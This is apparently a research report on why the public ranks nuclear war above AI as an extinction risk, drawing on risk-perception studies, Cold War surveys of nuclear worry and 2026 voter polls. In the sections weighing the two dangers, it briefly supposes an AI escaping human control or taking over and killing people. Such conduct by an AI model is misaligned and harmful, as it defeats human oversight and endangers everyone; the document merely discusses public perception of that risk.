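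The experts' risk ratings closely matched each hazard's annual deaths. Lay people's ratings were only loosely related to annual deaths, but closely related to dread and to how likely an accident was to be fatal. Respondents rated nuclear power poorly on nearly every scale. The Reactor Safety Study of the time estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths, but almost 40% of respondents expected nuclear power to kill more than 10,000 people in a disastrous year, perhaps partly because some were picturing a bomb.

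According to *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence*, earlier psychometric research found that people dread nuclear war intensely but think it fairly unlikely. We can infer that nuclear weapons probably seem more familiar than AI, because people have known about them since 1945 and physicists understand how they work.

Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024), in *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, also used these scales to collect ratings of 1,004 possible hazards, including AI and nuclear energy. They finished in October 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out, and their article analyses the hazards as a set without comparing AI and nuclear war. AI's position on the scales is therefore partly guesswork. It is probably high on unfamiliarity and in the middle on dread, because the term covers spelling checkers as well as machines that take over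 the world. A question specifically about AI escaping human control might produce as much dread as one about nuclear war. *The Influence of Different Types of Trust, Perceived Objectivity, and Perceived Risk* notes that people may not see AI as a hazard at all.

AI's novelty doesn't make it seem much riskier, probably because unfamiliarity affects people's judgments of risk less than dread does. Hussain and colleagues found that two dimensions accounted for almost 80% of the variation in their ratings, but most of that came from the first, which included dread and deadliness and had a correlation of 0.82 with perceived risk. The second explained only slightly more than the third, fourth or fifth. Some of the scales meant to measure unfamiliarity also went with the first dimension at least as much as with the second. Nuclear war scores higher than AI on the first dimension, which explains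 most of the differences in how people rate hazards.

### What people can picture

Hiroshima and Nagasaki give people two real nuclear attacks to picture, and AI has no equivalent. This should affect how people judge the two dangers, because they tend to think an event more probable when they can easily remember or imagine an example. Hussain and colleagues also used a large collection of the words people think of when they see another word. These associations alone could account for about 75% of the variation in how risky the hazards seemed. They may not cause the ratings, though, since anything that seems dangerous will also remind people of other dangerous things.

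The invasion of Ukraine is better evidence, because the share of Britons naming nuclear war rose after it began. But people don't need a past catastrophe to take a danger seriously. In 2024, more Britons named climate change than nuclear weapons as a likely cause of extinction, although no climate disaster has destroyed a city as suddenly as the atomic bombs did. People have seen floods and heatwaves and can easily imagine them getting worse. It is harder to imagine how a chatbot's mistakes could lead to human extinction.

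People can also explain roughly how a nuclear bomb would kill them, but some of the dissenters couldn't explain how AI would. One couldn't see "how it could possibly achieve it without a physical body", and another didn't understand why nobody would just shut the computer off. If people's estimates are low because they can't picture a mechanism, describing one should raise them. Kestin and Soares found something like this at their Harvard event, where people who had known only a little about the subject raised their estimates by an average of 12 percentage points.

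Their results from before the event support this explanation less well. People who already knew the arguments gave estimates similar to those of people who didn't, so the effect of hearing a mechanism may wear off, or counterarguments may cancel it out. The speaker may also have contributed more to the rise than the mechanism did.

People may also fear nuclear war more because it would have human culprits. In Chapman University's 2025 fear survey, a Russian nuclear attack scored about 10 points higher than a nuclear accident, but an attack would also kill far more people than a meltdown, so the gap isn't clear evidence that intent matters. Quinnipiac found that Americans are more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity than about AI acting alone, which fits this idea better. Some of the dissenters also thought that a machine without emotions would have no reason to take over. Experts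 argue that a goal that conflicts with ours would be reason enough, but such a goal is harder to picture than an enemy.

Personal experience could make people more or less afraid of AI. Someone who uses it every day may find it impressive, useful or hopelessly clumsy, whereas hardly anybody has handled a nuclear weapon. Surveys conflict on whether users are more afraid than non-users, and they can't show whether use changed anyone's mind. *First interactions with generative chatbots shape local but not global sentiments*, by Schmidt, Bersch and colleagues, reports an experiment with 220 people in April 2023, when many still had little or no experience of chatbots. Some had a short conversation with one and others did not. A first conversation did not change feelings about AI in general. This is some evidence against a large effect of personal use, though a few minutes with a chatbot is a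 poor test of what years of daily use might do.

Fiction has probably given more people an image of killer AI than any expert has, and it may also have made the idea seem silly. One dissenter wrote, "I think these people watch a little too many sci fi movies," but only about ten of the 342 dissenters mentioned science fiction. There are also plenty of films about nuclear war, such as *Dr. Strangelove*, and they haven't made people doubt that nuclear weapons exist. Fiction may make a danger less believable mainly when people haven't encountered it anywhere else.

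### Liking a technology and fearing it

People get medical advice, homework help and quicker paperwork from AI. Governments say the main benefit of nuclear weapons is that they deter war, but nobody can see a war that didn't happen. This difference could affect how dangerous the two seem, even though we can learn little from a helpful chatbot about whether a later system might kill everyone.

*The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues, 2000) proposed that people judge a thing's risks and benefits by consulting their overall good or bad feeling about it, a mental shortcut psychologists call the *affect heuristic*. If they like it, they rate its benefits high and its risks low, and if they dislike it they do the reverse. In reality, riskier activities probably tend to have greater benefits, because people don't put up with an activity that is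 both dangerous and useless.

To test whether people judge hazards by a quick feeling, Finucane's team asked 54 Australian psychology students to rate the risk and benefit of 23 hazards, and gave about half of them only 5.2 seconds per rating. The time limit should have strengthened the inverse link between the two ratings if the students were relying on a quick feeling, and weakened it if they were carefully weighing risks against benefits. For a given hazard, the correlation between risk and benefit ratings across students averaged −0.37 with the time limit and −0.12 without it. For nuclear power plants, the figures were −0.30 and −0.07.

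The groups were small, and the difference was weaker when Finucane and colleagues calculated a separate correlation for each student (−0.45 against −0.33 on average, a borderline result). In their second experiment, they tested the cause more directly by giving people information designed to change how much they liked something. People's judgements of both its risks and its benefits changed too.

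Correlational evidence for AI comes from Germany. In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) asked 1,100 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts to each rate 15 of 71 statements about what AI might do within ten years. Members of the public who saw more risk in AI tended to see less benefit, with a correlation of −0.64. The correlation among experts was −0.30, so their risk ratings predicted their benefit ratings far less well. This difference would be expected if lay people rely more than experts on a general feeling about AI. The public also thought "AI will destroy humanity" more likely than the experts did.

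Other studies fit the heuristic less well. *Beyond Risk Reduction*, a 2026 study from China, cites growing evidence that people often see AI as both very useful and very risky. *Ethical concerns toward medical artificial intelligence and acceptance intentions* even found that people who saw more risk in medical AI had a more favourable attitude to it. The researchers had predicted the opposite and advise caution about the result. Perhaps people who have thought hard about a particular use of AI notice more of both its benefits and its risks, while people asked about AI as a whole rely on their general feeling.

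The heuristic would explain why nearly 9% of the dissenters brought up AI's benefits when asked about extinction. Some had a better reason, such as hoping that AI would improve humanity's chances of survival, while others just disliked the pessimism.

If the heuristic lowers the perceived risk of AI, its effect should now be weaker in America, where the public seems to have become less favourable to AI. In one of Rethink Priorities' early surveys, 48% leaned towards thinking that AI would do more good than harm, and 31% towards more harm than good. By September 2026, a majority in Quinnipiac's poll expected more harm than good, although the questions differed. A proper test would give a random half of a sample an article about AI's medical successes, then ask everyone how likely AI is to cause human extinction.

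### Which danger deserves the higher rating?

None of these explanations shows that the public's ranking is wrong. A danger can be easy to picture and also be the greater one. A simple argument for putting nuclear war first goes like this:

1. A danger deserves a higher rating if people have already seen the steps that lead to it.
2. People have seen the steps that lead to a nuclear catastrophe. Two bombs have destroyed two cities, and governments now hold thousands more.
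3. Nobody has seen an AI system take control of anything large and use it to kill people.
4. Nuclear war therefore deserves the higher rating.

Premise 2 is true of mass death but not of extinction. We know from Hiroshima what a nuclear bomb does to a city, but not whether burning hundreds of cities would starve everyone on earth. The argument works well if "greater danger" means the one more likely to kill a billion people. It works less well for extinction, because both dangers would then depend on steps that nobody has seen.

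Premise 1 also has a weakness. Someone who followed it in 1944 would have rated the atomic bomb below poison gas, because nobody had yet seen an atomic explosion. Still, many feared technologies never cause the harm people feared, so it seems reasonable to give some weight to a track record.

The argument for putting AI first starts from the size of the loss:

1. An event that kills everyone is much worse than one that leaves survivors, who could rebuild and have descendants.
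2. A nuclear war would probably leave survivors, but an AI that had taken control and wanted people gone might not.
3. Such an AI is likely enough that this greater loss outweighs any difference in probability.
4. AI therefore deserves the higher rating.

Two people who agree on every probability can still disagree about whether AI or nuclear war is the greater danger, because they value future generations differently. Suppose a war between Russia and the United States would kill 5 billion people and has a 4% chance of happening. Extinction would kill about 8 billion, or 1.6 times as many. If we count only people alive now, AI is the greater danger when its chance of causing extinction is above 4% ÷ 1.6, or 2.5%. If we also count everyone who would otherwise have been born, extinction might be a thousand times worse than the war, and the threshold would fall to 0.004%.

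The low threshold in the second case is also the best reason to distrust the argument. Once the loss is large enough, almost any extinction scenario, even an alien invasion, outweighs nuclear war. A defender has to show that AI is a more realistic danger than aliens, which is easy given what AI companies are openly trying to build. It is much harder to show that the chance is 3% rather than 0.003%, so the argument still depends on explaining how AI would cause extinction.

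Both arguments also treat AI and nuclear war as separate dangers, but the two overlap. An AI system that misread a radar signal could lead a government to believe it was under attack, and one that helped design weapons could make them available to more people. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 AI experts rated 24 risks from AI in late 2025. Weapons and cyberattacks, a category that includes nuclear weapons, were among the five they expected to do the most severe harm within five years. In *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025), 1,850 members of the public leaned slightly towards agreeing that military AI can lead to unintended escalation or conflict. Their average answer was about 4.5 on a scale from 1 (completely disagree) to 7 (completely agree).

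If a survey asks people to choose between AI and nuclear war, a nuclear war started by AI does not fit neatly under either answer. Denise, the bus dispatcher, gave nuclear war an 8% chance of ending humanity and AI a 5% chance. Suppose 2 of those 8 percentage points come from wars that begin with a military AI's mistake. If she counts these under AI instead, her answers become 6% for nuclear war and 7% for AI. A pollster would then record her as thinking AI is the greater danger, even though her expectations about the future have not changed.

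## Cold War evidence on why people who feared nuclear war seldom worried about it

In the early 1980s, Americans answered questions about nuclear war much as they now answer questions about AI. They called the danger terrible when asked, but seldom thought about it otherwise. *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (Fiske, 1986) reviewed more than 50 studies of these reactions. Most were surveys of American adults, and the oldest was from 1945.

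The typical American in Fiske's review thought nuclear war fairly unlikely within ten years. The odds looked worse over a lifetime. People in a Pittsburgh telephone survey put the chance at one in three on average, and a Chicago sample put it at one in two. Most people also expected to die if war came. The share who rated their own chances of survival as poor had risen from about 40% in the 1950s to about 70%. Taking the Pittsburgh figure and treating death in a war as nearly certain gives

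P(dying in a nuclear war) = P(war) × P(dying if war comes) ≈ 1/3

When researchers asked what emotions nuclear war brought to mind, people named fear, terror and worry, but they did not worry about it often. Seventy-seven per cent supported a mutual freeze, in which the United States and the Soviet Union would both stop adding to their nuclear arms, and support hardly varied with sex, age, income or education. Most people took no further action, such as writing to politicians, signing petitions, or joining or funding an organisation.

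Fiske opened with a story in which a friend with cancer represented the average American, and her cancer represented the possibility of nuclear war. The friend knew she had a one-in-three chance of dying from the cancer, but she thought of her death mostly in the abstract and seldom worried. If someone asked, she said she was afraid, and she preferred effective treatment to nothing, but she believed she couldn't change her odds and carried on with her normal life. Some people called her brave, and others said she was denying reality.

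The friend is a literary device, so although the story makes calm look normal, it isn't evidence about how people cope with cancer. The friend is calm, but Fiske remarked later in the chapter that most people given such a diagnosis would doubtless be very upset.

Timing also weakens the comparison. A dangerous cancer might kill within a few years, but the Pittsburgh respondents were thinking about the rest of their lives. If the risk were the same every year for forty years, the yearly chance of war would be

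1 − (2/3)^(1/40) ≈ 1%

and the chance over ten years would be about 10%, which many people would call fairly unlikely. A yearly risk of 1% is also roughly an American's chance of dying from any cause at the age of sixty, and most sixty-year-olds don't live in dread.

Fiske's typical American is partly a composite, because the figures on survival, the nuclear freeze and worry come from different surveys. Several of the studies were unpublished conference papers. Fiske also described worry inconsistently, writing once that the typical adult worried seldom or relatively little, and elsewhere that most people reported at least moderate worry. Both could be true if people who rarely thought about nuclear war still called themselves moderately worried when asked.

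### Worry and despair among high-school seniors

The best evidence that expecting a catastrophe and worrying about it can be separate comes from teenagers. The University of Michigan's Monitoring the Future survey has covered American high-school seniors every year since 1975. Between 16,000 and 19,000 took part each year from 1976 to 1982, according to *Children's and Adolescents' Perceptions of the Threat of Nuclear War* (Beardslee, 1986). They reported how often they worried about the chance of nuclear war and whether they agreed that nuclear or biological annihilation would probably be humanity's fate in their lifetime.

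| Share of high-school seniors | 1976 | 1982 |
|---|---|---|
| Boys who never worried about nuclear war | 19.9% | 4.6% |
| Boys who often worried about it | 7.2% | 31.2% |
| Boys who expected annihilation in their lifetime | 23.1% | 35.3% |
| Girls who expected annihilation in their lifetime | 20.2% | 36.0% |

Although worry and pessimism rose together, Diamond and Bachman (1986), in *High school seniors and the nuclear threat, 1975-1984*, found that the pessimists were not the ones worrying. They divided what other researchers called "nuclear anxiety" into two responses, whose definitions Powell (2023) quotes in a history thesis, *Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter*. Students high in *nuclear concern* frequently worried about the risk of nuclear war, so this "concern" is closer to what this report calls worry. Students high in *nuclear despair* thought annihilation likely and doubted that the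 human race would survive.

Worry and despair were almost unrelated. Students who worried often were more interested in government and social problems and more inclined to take part in politics. They also tended to believe that political action could work, according to the summary of a companion paper, *Nuclear Despair and Nuclear Concern among U.S. High School Seniors*. They tended to oppose unilateral disarmament, so they weren't pacifists. Students high in despair were more likely to feel worthless, dissatisfied with life and alienated from their communities, and they distrusted political institutions.

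If the worry and annihilation answers had been unrelated among boys in 1982, about 11% of them (0.312 × 0.353) would have both worried often and expected annihilation. Another 24% would have expected annihilation without worrying often. A large group can therefore hold a frightening belief without thinking about it much, even while the national averages for belief and worry are both rising.

Diamond and Bachman built each measure from only one or two survey items, which makes correlations look weaker than they are. Students who agreed that humanity is doomed may also have been expressing a bleak mood more than a forecast, which would explain why despair went with feeling worthless. *The possibility of nuclear war*, a questionnaire study of 116 American adults, found instead that people who thought nuclear war more probable tended to report more distress. Its sample was small and better educated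 than the country as a whole, but the result is a reason not to assume that belief and worry are as separate in adults as they were in these students.

As the decade went on, teenagers tended to retreat to the view that nuclear war was not imminent, rather than simply give up hope, according to the University of Michigan's summary of *High school seniors and the nuclear threat 1975-1984*. The summary recommends that campaigners stress how soon a war might come, because young people already knew how much damage it would do.

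### What *The Day After* changed

On 20 November 1983, ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a television film that showed a nuclear war and its aftermath in realistic detail. Between 80 and 100 million Americans watched it. Schools had warned children not to watch alone, conservatives had attacked the film as propaganda, and anti-nuclear groups hoped it would win them recruits. The broadcast gave psychologists a rare chance to study how people react when so many of them think about a catastrophe at once.

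The clearest effect was that people reported thinking about nuclear war more after the broadcast. Fiske also found that far fewer said they put it out of their minds. The effect faded after several weeks. People who hadn't seen the film also thought about nuclear war more, so the publicity probably mattered more than the film.

People came to expect fewer survivors, less food and poorer medical care after a nuclear war, and some studies found that they also felt more worried. Some people rang a free telephone number or contacted anti-nuclear groups, mostly to ask for information, but the White House and Congress did not receive large numbers of calls or letters.

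Fiske cites more than a dozen reports, based on national, local and classroom samples, that found no measurable change in policy preferences after *The Day After* was broadcast. For *Before and after the day after*, Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986) telephoned random samples of Americans on the evening of the broadcast, some before it and some after, and found that the film had not transformed views of nuclear arms. The one surprise was that President Reagan gained support, even though many of the film's admirers opposed his arms build-up. The researchers attributed this to people rallying round the flag.

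One reason for the lack of change is that most people already wanted a freeze, so support had little room to grow. The film also didn't recommend a policy, so a viewer could conclude that the country needed fewer missiles or that it needed enough to deter any attack.

Researchers disagree about whether the film made people feel more helpless. Fiske reported essentially no effect on efficacy or on the perceived likelihood of war, but Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, found that both had changed. They surveyed the same people two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards. Respondents felt less able to help prevent a nuclear war and had less desire to survive one, but they were more likely to say they intended to do something about it, especially if they had watched the film. If low efficacy were the only thing holding people back, their intentions should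 have weakened. Greater salience apparently offset the drop in efficacy, at least temporarily and in what people said they planned to do.

Even that autumn's enormous publicity didn't start a lasting rise in fear. Three weeks before the film, the astronomer Carl Sagan introduced the theory of nuclear winter in *Parade*, a magazine with about 80 million readers. In Powell's survey data, expectations of nuclear war peaked in 1982 and were already falling when the article and the film appeared. Powell thinks fear of nuclear war depended heavily on more immediate troubles, such as unemployment.

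### The argument for denial

Robert Jay Lifton, a psychiatrist who had interviewed survivors of Hiroshima, thought most people still feared nuclear war but hid the fear from themselves. He called this *psychic numbing*, which he defined in an interview on Columbia University's *Dr. Robert Jay Lifton* page as a "diminished capacity or inclination to feel". He did not think the condition was permanent, and in *Beyond psychic numbing* (1982) he found hope in the growing movement against nuclear arms.

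The argument for denial can be set out like this:

1. People believe that they may well die in a nuclear war.
2. Anyone who grasps that they may well die feels distress.
3. Most people report little distress.
4. Most people are therefore suppressing their distress.

Premise 1 assumes that people meant the probabilities they stated. Lay estimates of extinction vary greatly with the answer format, so "one in three" may not have been a firm belief either. A person might have chosen it to mean "it could happen". If so, the lack of worry needs much less explanation, because people don't need to suppress distress about something they don't really expect.

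This can't account for everyone. About a quarter of Americans in a 1983 Gallup poll called nuclear war fairly likely within ten years, and they answered in words, so they hadn't mishandled a percentage. Most people also gave the same grim answer about their own survival, and some of them surely meant it.

Helen Caldicott's case casts doubt on Premise 2. Caldicott, an Australian paediatrician, was America's best-known campaigner against nuclear war, and her speeches frightened audiences across the country. She clearly understood the danger, yet she told an interviewer that most of the time she didn't think about it, and that she sewed for her children and made cakes. If she could have calm days, calm isn't good evidence that somebody has failed to face the facts.

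The *risk as feelings* theory, which George Loewenstein and three colleagues published in 2001, explains why premise 2 can fail. People judge a risk mostly by how probable the event is and how bad it would be, but their feelings depend more on how vivid and near the danger is, and on whether they have experienced something like it. So someone on the glass floor of a tall building may know that it is safe and still be afraid, while someone who believes that a war could kill them may feel nothing because the war is a vague event in an unknown year.

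People's images of nuclear war fit this account. In the Pittsburgh survey, their descriptions contained about twice as much abstract as concrete content, and they mentioned ruined buildings more than suffering people. Hiroshima's survivors, by contrast, talked almost entirely about human misery. "Utter destruction" describes a nuclear war correctly but is hard to picture. People who had detailed images of bodies and burning buildings were more likely to be activists, although activism may also have supplied the images.

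Premise 3 is mostly right for adults. The main exception is young people, who reported much more worry than their parents. Some clinicians found deep fear in long interviews, but their patients were not typical, and some may have chosen a therapist known as a peace activist. Men may also have been less willing than women to admit to worry. Fiske thought that researchers needed to conduct long interviews with a representative sample, and that nobody had done so.

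Even if all three premises were true of somebody, the conclusion would need more support. Fiske argues that most people were calm because they believed they could do nothing about nuclear war, and that their calm was reasonable on that assumption. One citizen's letter rarely changes foreign policy, and some scholars thought even collective opinion had little influence on it. Worrying every day would have made people unhappy without making them safer.

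Feeling powerless to prevent nuclear war justifies calm better than it explains it, because people don't usually stop worrying when they notice that worry is pointless. When researchers asked 913 teenagers in California to rate 20 possible worries, the death of a parent came first, bad grades second and nuclear war third, though teenagers can do far less about a parent's death than about their grades. Feeling powerless explains much more easily why people did not campaign, since they expected campaigning to waste their time and effort.

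*People's Reactions to Nuclear War* (Fiske, 1987), a journal version of the review, adds that most people pay little attention to any political issue and rarely do more than vote. Nobody attributes inaction on an issue like farm subsidies to repressed fear. Because inaction is normal, researchers don't need denial to explain it in the case of nuclear war either.

Fiske suggested that researchers' own concern had misled them. People tend to assume that others share their attitudes, a bias known as *false consensus*. A psychologist who thinks about nuclear war every day may therefore conclude that a calm public is just as frightened underneath.

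### Telling the explanations apart

The explanations overlap, but they lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | Why people seem calm | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Denial | They suppress their distress | People who report no worry show bodily stress or avoid reminders |
| Low efficacy | Worry would achieve nothing | People think and worry more after learning of an action that works |
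| Uncertain probabilities | They don't firmly expect to die | People who give the same estimate in every format worry more than the rest |
| Risk as feelings | The danger is abstract and far off | Vivid detail raises worry without raising the estimate |

The reaction to *The Day After* is at best weak evidence that people were in denial about nuclear war. We would not expect people who were working hard to avoid the subject to watch a film about it in such numbers, or to phone for more information afterwards. But someone who thinks people had numbed themselves to the threat could reply that the film briefly broke through their defences, which would also explain why the effect faded.

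The film is better evidence for risk as feelings, since Fiske found that it gave people more detailed images and somewhat stronger emotions without changing how likely they thought war was. Schofield and Pavelchak's results are less helpful because the estimates changed too. The changes also appeared in people who hadn't watched the film and could have got their images only from the publicity.

Surveys often found that people who felt more able to make a difference worried more. In a Toronto study of more than 1,000 students, those who reported fear or anxiety almost every day felt more able to influence politics. In Finland, where 81% of nearly 7,000 young people named war as one of their three main fears, those who were confident they could help prevent it were more anxious about it. The most worried of the Californian teenagers were more hopeful that nuclear war could be prevented, and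 they scored higher on self-esteem.

Fiske's account predicts this, because people have more reason to think about a problem they can help solve. A denial account can predict it too. *Coping with serious threat* describes a theory by Irving Janis and Leon Mann in which people confront a stressful decision only while they hope to find a good answer. Once they lose that hope, they avoid the subject to protect themselves. Both accounts predict that people without hope will report little worry, but only the denial account implies that they have distress to avoid.

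Asking people whether they worry therefore can't establish whether they are suppressing worry. A researcher could measure heart rate or sweating while people looked at pictures of missiles and of something equally unpleasant, such as house fires. If people who claimed not to worry about nuclear war reacted more strongly to the missiles than to the fires, suppression would become more believable. The comparison is needed because any unpleasant picture can provoke a strong reaction.

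In the study of 116 adults, those who coped by mentally distancing themselves from the threat reported less distress, as the denial account predicts. But those who tried to escape or avoid the subject reported more distress, which the researcher had not expected. Perhaps avoidance doesn't work very well, or perhaps distressed people have more to avoid, but a single questionnaire can't show whether the avoidance or the distress came first.

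Behaviour could test how firmly people held their beliefs. Someone who really believes they have a one-in-three chance of dying early has less reason to save for retirement, and political scientists have studied whether expecting nuclear war affects saving. Asking the same savers to estimate the risk both as a percentage and as odds would help.

Until somebody runs such tests, denial seems the weakest explanation of why most people were calm, though it may well be true of some. Most of the pattern can be explained by people's vague image of nuclear war as a distant event and their ordinary inattention to politics, without assuming a hidden terror that almost no survey detected.

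### Activists and the case against frightening people

Anti-nuclear activists thought about nuclear war much more than other Americans did, and they believed that citizens could do something about it. But the difference in attention was smaller than one might expect, because activists reported thinking about nuclear war for several minutes a day and everyone else thought about it less. Fiske counted as activists even people who had only written to Congress or donated money.

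Activists thought nuclear war could be prevented but not survived. Survivalists, who built shelters and stored food, thought the opposite. They rated nuclear war as fairly probable but didn't report being worried, presumably because they expected to live through it. Activists also had friends and relatives who supported their activism, and many had campaigned on other issues before. Campaigning may have increased their confidence and kept the subject on their minds, so we can't assume giving someone more confidence would turn them into an activist.

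Many campaigners nevertheless tried to recruit people by frightening them. They gave the name "bombing run" to Caldicott's standard speech, which described what a nuclear bomb would do to the listeners' own town. One evening somebody interrupted it to say they knew all that and ask what they could do. Peter Sandman and JoAnn Valenti told this story in *Scared stiff* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 1986), where they argued that activists should stop trying to scare people.

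Sandman and Valenti had to account for a good deal of research that seemed to contradict them. In a famous 1953 experiment on persuading ninth-graders to brush their teeth, a lecture about oral cancer worked less well than a milder talk. But two reviews in the 1980s found that more frightening messages generally changed behaviour more. Sandman and Valenti replied that nearly all of these studies used audiences who weren't much bothered to begin with. They wrote that graphic descriptions of house fires may sell smoke alarms but are no use to a person whose house is already burning.

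The reply works only if most Americans were in the burning house, already terrified or numb. Sandman and Valenti had little evidence for this. They acknowledged that inactive adults reported little fear, but said this was unsurprising because constant fear would be intolerable. If reported fear is evidence of terror and its absence is evidence of numbness, no survey answer could count against the theory. They also dismissed apathy too quickly. People can lose interest in a danger because they think it has shrunk. *From Activism to Apathy* (Boyer, 1984) describes how Americans welcomed the 1963 test ban treaty as a first step towards freedom from the nuclear menace, and public involvement then stayed low for much of the next two decades.

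Sandman and Valenti's advice doesn't depend on numbing, though. They recommended appealing to anger, love and hope, and wanted organisers to offer newcomers a first action that was easy, public and likely to feel effective. Signing a petition might do, since people were more willing to read a leaflet after signing than before. One review they cited found strong evidence that people were more inclined to act on solutions they thought would work, however frightened they were. Fiske, who was much more doubtful about numbing, also concluded that a frightening message needed to come with something useful an ordinary person could do.

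The freeze movement shows that many people can support a cause while few work for it. According to Sandman and Valenti, it attracted millions of new activists in 1982 because it offered them credible hope. By 1985 many had lost that hope, and some had gone back to doing nothing. Even several million activists would have been a small part of a population of more than 230 million. Several states and cities held referendums on a freeze, which let supporters do more than answer a poll without giving up much time. The 77% support was real in a sense, but politicians could infer very little from it about how many people would write, donate or change their vote over the issue.

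### What researchers have learned since

Interest in these questions fell sharply when the Cold War ended. For *People's Responses to Nuclear Weapons* (2026), Kause, Fischer and colleagues, including Fiske, searched for research published between 1987 and January 2024. They screened 18,505 search results and found 256 suitable articles, most from around the end of the Cold War or after 2020. Of the 483 authors, 84% had published only one of these articles.

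Most of the newer articles, many of them by political scientists, instead study whether the public would approve of using nuclear weapons or supports particular nuclear policies. Few of the 256 articles in the review examined how the war in Ukraine had affected people's responses, and only 57 had samples that represented the general population. Most participants lived in the United States or other Western countries.

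Feelings are the least well measured part of the puzzle Fiske described. Only eight articles used a tested scale for feelings, compared with 22 for beliefs and ten for actions. Some scales include questions about a knot in the stomach or disturbed sleep, which helps separate anxiety from a considered opinion. One scale has a section on denial that measures excessive optimism about humanity's ability to deal with nuclear weapons. A person who is hopeful for good reasons could score as a denier, so the scale can't show whether optimism comes from suppressed fear.

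The evidence about nuclear worry is therefore mostly forty years old, and nobody yet knows whether today's adults worry about nuclear war as rarely as the adults Fiske wrote about. Kause and colleagues found renewed interest in the field but no coherent research community. They recommend more representative samples and studies that follow the same people over time.

### How far the pattern carries over to AI

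With AI, too, what people say when asked differs from what they think about on an ordinary day. In 2023, nearly half of Americans were concerned about AI ending the human race, but in daily life most worried little about AI. The Cold War studies suggest that we don't need a special explanation for this combination, and certainly don't need to assume that people are secretly terrified.

The argument that people are in denial is even weaker for AI. Almost everyone in 1983 accepted that nuclear weapons existed and could kill them, but many people today doubt that AI could kill everyone. Premise 1 is therefore false for a larger share of the public. Others think the danger is far off, as the high-school seniors did with nuclear war, including some of those who rejected the CAIS statement.

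Risk as feelings also implies that people would worry less about extinction from AI than about nuclear war if they thought the two equally likely, because an AI takeover is harder to picture. Everyday contact with AI may not change that. Denise, the bus dispatcher, may use AI at work all afternoon without being reminded of the chance of extinction she once gave a pollster. Nuclear missiles were kept out of sight, but seeing one would have reminded people of what it was for.

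Distrust of leaders, by contrast, could make people more uneasy about AI. In the study of 116 adults, people who trusted political leaders were less distressed about nuclear war, and most Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. But the study was small and can't show that trust caused the difference, and people who distrust a chief executive may expect higher prices or lost jobs rather than extinction.

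People's sense of whether they can reduce the risk is harder to compare. Preventing nuclear war required two hostile governments to agree, and ordinary Americans had no say in the Soviet one. Private companies build most advanced AI, and people can refuse to buy their products or ask their own government to regulate them. But a boycott or a national law may do little if companies elsewhere keep building it, so people could easily feel as powerless about AI as they once did about the arms race.

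Like *The Day After*, the warnings of September 2026 put a possible catastrophe in the news for weeks. The polls that followed within days or weeks may have caught people when they were thinking about it most. If the pattern of 1983 holds, people will soon think about extinction less often, while their opinions about policy stay much the same. AI could break that pattern, because AI companies keep releasing new systems, whereas the film was a single event. A good way to find out would be to ask Rethink Priorities' question about daily worry now and repeat it in a few months, preferably with the same people.

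## How high AI ranks among people's priorities

In a poll of 3,008 registered American voters, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. The Argument, an American magazine, ran the poll between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Jain (2026) reports in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that exactly a quarter of voters expected extinction but did not rank AI highly.

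Of the voters who expected extinction, 25 ÷ 27, or about 93%, therefore left AI out of their top two issues, and about 7% included it. Among all other voters, about 5% included it. Expecting extinction barely made people more likely to rank AI highly, and the gap is small enough to come from rounding. If the two answers had nothing to do with each other, the share who expected extinction without ranking AI highly would be

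0.27 × (1 − 0.06) ≈ 25%

which is what the poll found. It also follows that about two-thirds of the voters who did rank AI highly didn't think it likely to cause extinction. They presumably had something else in mind, such as jobs or electricity bills.

### Does a low ranking mean people don't care?

These figures don't support the headline's claim that people "don't care." Voters who can choose only two issues have to leave out all the others, however much those matter to them. Someone who ranked AI third would be left out of the 6%, just as Denise, the dispatcher who ranked it seventh out of ten, would be.

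The same limit applies to a survey for the news company Puck, in which 1,004 likely voters chose the biggest and second-biggest issues facing the country from a list of 16. According to Puck's *July 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026), 45% chose the cost of living and 4% chose AI. Education, abortion, gun rights and drug abuse got 2% each. A low share doesn't necessarily mean that people don't care about an issue, since few would say Americans are indifferent to abortion or their children's schools. The same voters were split on whether AI would do humanity more harm (39%) or more good (38%), which means that many who didn't choose AI as a top issue still expected it to do more harm than good.

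People can also care about AI but have little reason to vote on it, because they expect both parties to handle it badly. In October 2026, ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos (2026) asked Americans which party they trusted to do a better job on each of 13 issues. On AI, 49% trusted neither party, the highest figure for any of the issues, ahead of corruption in government at 41%.

Still, the result is odd if people meant their answers literally. A person who thinks AI will probably kill everyone has a strong reason to put it above grocery prices. Perhaps some voters were thinking of the distant future, since Jain mentions no time frame for extinction. Others may have used "likely" loosely, given how unstable lay estimates of extinction are. A pollster could learn more by asking when people expect extinction, and by giving them 100 points to divide among the issues instead of two choices.

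### AI in the 2026 midterm elections

Gallup (2026) regularly asks Americans an open question, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" Gallup's *Most Important Problem* table has no separate category for AI. The closest category, "Advancement of computers/technology", stood at 1% or less in every month from April to September 2026. Gallup may have counted complaints about AI taking jobs under unemployment.

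Gallup's September poll began on the first of the month, probably too early to capture much of the effect of that month's warnings from inside the AI companies. The poll could also have missed a small rise, since 1% of a sample of 1,000 is only ten people.

AI still ranks low when people can name more issues but have to think of them themselves. In AP-NORC's *2026* (2025), a December 2025 poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, Americans named up to five issues that they wanted the government to prioritise. AI isn't among the ten leading answers that AP-NORC lists, which range from immigration, at 44%, to taxes, at 13%. The two-issue limit therefore can't be the only reason for AI's low ranking.

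Many more people pick AI as a priority when pollsters name it and don't tightly limit the number of issues they can choose. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) describes an AP-NORC poll of 1,119 adults from October 2026, in which 35% counted AI among the most important issues in their vote. The economy was at 85%, the cost of living at 84%, healthcare at 69% and the war with Iran at 64%. These five shares add up to 337%, so people must have chosen more than three issues on average.

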